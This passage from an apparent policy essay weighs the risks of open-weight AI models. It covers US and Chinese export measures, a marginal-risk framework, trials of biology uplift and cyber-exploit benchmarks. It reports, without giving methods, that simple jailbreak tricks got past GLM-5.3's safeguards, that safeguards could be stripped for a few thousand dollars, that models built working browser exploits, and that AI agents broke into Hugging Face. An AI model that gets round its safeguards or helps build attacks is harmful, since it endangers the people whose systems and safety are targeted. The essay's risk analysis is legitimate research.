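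The usable chokepoints for open models come before release, and Klyman and Piliero name chips as the one part of AI that governments can control. Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by accessing them remotely, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such access (discussed in Michelle Nie Duncan's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*). Such a rule may delay the next Chinese model, but it does not affect those already released.

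*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. It cites a British government estimate from July that the leading ones were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. By September the gap looked no wider. An American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits by itself, at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts this in a joint report with the House's China committee, and puts the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

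The two committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report on 20 November 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) explains that it followed a seven-month investigation into how American companies had built Chinese models into their products. The main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs prefer a comparison with Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks before Congress paid $5 billion to remove it. They think models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it and rename it, and its customers may never learn where it came from. They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distil American models.

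The 12 recommendations reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) fit the Huawei comparison better than the nuclear one. They include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a bill of materials for AI products, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. These measures would protect buyers from depending on a rival state. None would stop a hacker from downloading Zhipu's model, and the national effort would add to the supply of open weights, the opposite of what Hinton asked for in 2024.

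The chairs' preference for an American alternative is easier to understand because a ban alone could do little. A national ban binds only developers within that country's reach. If the United States forbade all open releases, Zhipu's weights would still be on foreign websites and on the disks of everyone who had copied them. A ban on using Chinese models would stop law-abiding companies such as Airbnb from using them, but not people who are willing to break the law. According to a commentary in Just Security, ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China down, and would steer universities, start-ups and poorer governments towards Chinese models.

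A national ban can still be useful, depending on how far the country's own developers are ahead of any foreign company that publishes its weights. If American labs lead by five months, an American ban might keep the newest abilities from criminals for about five months, which could be enough time to patch a good deal of software. If foreign open models catch up, the ban achieves nothing.

China's decision may now matter more than any other country's. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (as Zhipu is known abroad) to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went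 as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026).

On 16 October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through the developer's own service (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a potential shift away from open weights (*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*). Beijing seems motivated more by rivalry with Washington than by fear of criminals, but the rule would make the distinction Hinton wanted between letting people use a model and giving them its weights.

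If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, an American ban would achieve far more than it could now. The two countries might then come close to forming the kind of cartel Horowitz and Kahn describe, at least for the newest models and as long as nobody else caught up.

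## How much danger a release adds

A ban on open release can only help if released models give attackers something they could not get otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger marginal risk and argue that people should measure it. In Hinton's comparison to buying a nuclear weapon at Radio Shack, the marginal risk is clearly large, since almost nobody could get a finished bomb any other way. His comparison of weights to fissile material has to be tested, because it holds only if attackers are short of what the weights supply.

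### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their six-step method from the way computer-security experts analyse threats. In one example, they apply it to the use of AI to turn ordinary photographs of someone into sexual images without that person's consent.

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are. Here they are individuals or online groups, and they target people they know as well as public figures.
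2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long faked such images with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 with older AI techniques.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates this across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In this case they do, because a user can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person. Once someone shares the tuned model, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop.
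5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Many of these models run on an iPhone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading, though websites can remove versions tuned for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions. One is that people will go on misusing the models already released, however safe later ones are.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for these images but low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for security holes. Attackers already had free tools for that, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded at it with open models. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Keeping the weights closed would also help less than one might expect, because a developer can't easily tell a criminal looking for holes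 from a company checking its own software.

They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete when judged by the six steps. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as they point out, but it can't show by itself whether open models add risk. The gaps in the research therefore favored neither LeCun nor Hinton.

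The framework is partly compatible with Hinton's position. Kapoor and colleagues agree with him that a release is irreversible. They exclude AI takeover scenarios as speculative, but his argument about weights concerns human criminals, whom the framework covers. They also admit that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or account for dangers nobody has thought of. A developer could therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to release the model.

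### A baseline that moves

The marginal risk of a release depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 per cent a year, and ten developers release models one after another, each raising that chance by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds only one point to the existing risk, so a regulator who finds one point tolerable approves all ten. The chance is then 12 per cent a year, although nobody agreed to a ten-point increase.

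The problem is the choice of baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allow for others, including hypothetical ones. With a fixed baseline, such as the world before the first of the ten releases, the regulator would see the total increase in risk and could set a limit on it. But a fixed baseline can also mislead, because once nine of the models are out, refusing the tenth prevents one point of risk, not ten. It seems sensible to use the fixed baseline to decide general policy and the current one to estimate what a single refusal would achieve.

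*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Zhipu, warns that small increases in risk can compound into a large one even when each release looks acceptable. It recommends that developers periodically review whether the trend across releases has changed which models are safe to publish. It also recommends that they test what an attacker could make of a model by fine-tuning it, and then place the model in one of three zones. A green model may be released in full, a yellow one gets a staged or restricted release, and a red one is withheld until the developer has evaluated it again.

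Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, for both the warning about compounding and the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. The two statements are compatible, since a series of releases could be worth its risks up to some point but not beyond it.

One of the framework's recommendations, on how thoroughly developers should test a model, again uses a moving baseline. The amount of testing depends partly on how the model compares with the best closed models, and a model well below them needs only light checks. As closed models improve, a model that can help build a weapon may drop into the lightest category even though it is just as able to help as before. The framework's "red lines", which describe unacceptable outcomes, should catch some of these cases.

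### Biology

The first studies of whether AI helps people make biological weapons found little added risk. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had teams plan attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Both studies are now out of date because they used much weaker models than today's. They also tested what people could find out or plan, not what they could do in a laboratory.

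*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

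Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). So few finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and there are signs of one. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

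Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and novices could not recognize the errors.

AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that a large part of what stops novices is a lack of skill in handling the materials, which they can't get by downloading a model. The evidence from 2025 models therefore suggests that, for biology, weights are a poor match for fissile material.

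That evidence may already be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments, a task similar to the work on which the 2025 models failed. It also says that current frontier models can accurately guide someone through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't show that the person could complete the work, but a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models might well produce a different result.

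Hong and colleagues also tested closed models, so their trial measures what AI adds beyond internet access. Measuring what an open release adds requires comparing open models with closed ones. OpenAI did this in 2025 with a version of its open-weight model gpt-oss that it had trained for misuse to estimate the worst case. In biology, that version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and at most slightly better than other open models. By that measure the release added little, though the baseline for the comparison with other open models changes as new ones are released.

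CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested a Chinese model that Zhipu released in June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time. The non-profit SaferAI tested the same model in August and found that it refused none of the tasks and was a few months behind closed models in both biology and hacking, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports.

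### Cyberattack

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate for vulnerability detection rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it thought such a change was under way. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit security holes, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

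The 2024 verdict isn't simply wrong, because Kapoor and colleagues assessed only one cyber risk, the search for security holes, and warned that others needed separate analysis. Turning a hole into a working attack is a different task, and until recently it took a skilled person.

In June, open models were still well behind Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on part of the Chrome browser, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

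The next open models got further. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the best closed models. Kimi K3 still averaged 17 steps on the network test, against 28.5 for the leading American models (TechInformed reported the figures). The two agencies thought it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no staff or software trying to stop the intruder.

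In August, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay does not seem to have achieved much. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past the safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time, while the same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in the result. But the comparison is the right one for marginal risk, because a criminal can get hacking help from GLM-5.3 that is unavailable from a protected closed model.

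Software makers often publish a fix some time before it reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, each for about $1,000 in computing. Skilled people could already build such attacks, but now an attacker without the skill can get one for about that price.

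Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about different defenders, since most hospitals don't employ people who can run such a model at short notice, as Hugging Face does.

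The fissile-material comparison is therefore considerably stronger for cyberattack than for biology. For a criminal without expert skills, the scarce ingredient was the ability to build an exploit, and a released model now supplies some of that ability. But in August, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open models would add compared with closed ones. None of these tests measures how much more damage real criminals do with an open model than without one, so there is no equivalent here of the laboratory trial in biology.

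### How long defenders have

If the best closed model gains a dangerous ability today, an open model will probably have it some months later. Until then, the developer can limit who uses the closed model, and defenders can use it to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has the same ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this period preparation time. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks its tests slightly understated the open models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

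Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. The gap in general ability looks shorter. Between January and May, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that a closed model reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

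Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and notes that companies may have had equally good models in private before then. A company's lead may therefore be longer than three months, but other defenders benefit only if the company shares the model with them early. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the partners it selected used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 came out, according to Fasano and colleagues.

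After a security hole is found, however, someone still has to write a fix and users have to install it. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers, as the Firefox test shows. Four months may be plenty for a browser that updates itself, but it is probably too short for a power station or a hospital running equipment that nobody has updated in years.

### Harm so far

Nobody appears to have traced a mass-harm event to an open-weight model. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, treats the first such attack as still to come. It considers how mistakes by AI distributors, developers and governments could contribute to one, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

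The lack of a disaster is reassuring evidence about the models of 2023 and 2024, which people have had years to misuse. It is weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for only about three months by the start of December. Investigators might also struggle to identify the model behind an attack, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with the developer.

The clearest harm from open models so far is sexual images of real people, which Kapoor and colleagues identified in 2024. These images have hurt many victims, one at a time, and were made with models small enough to run on a phone. Someone relying on either of Hinton's nuclear comparisons would not have thought to look for this harm.
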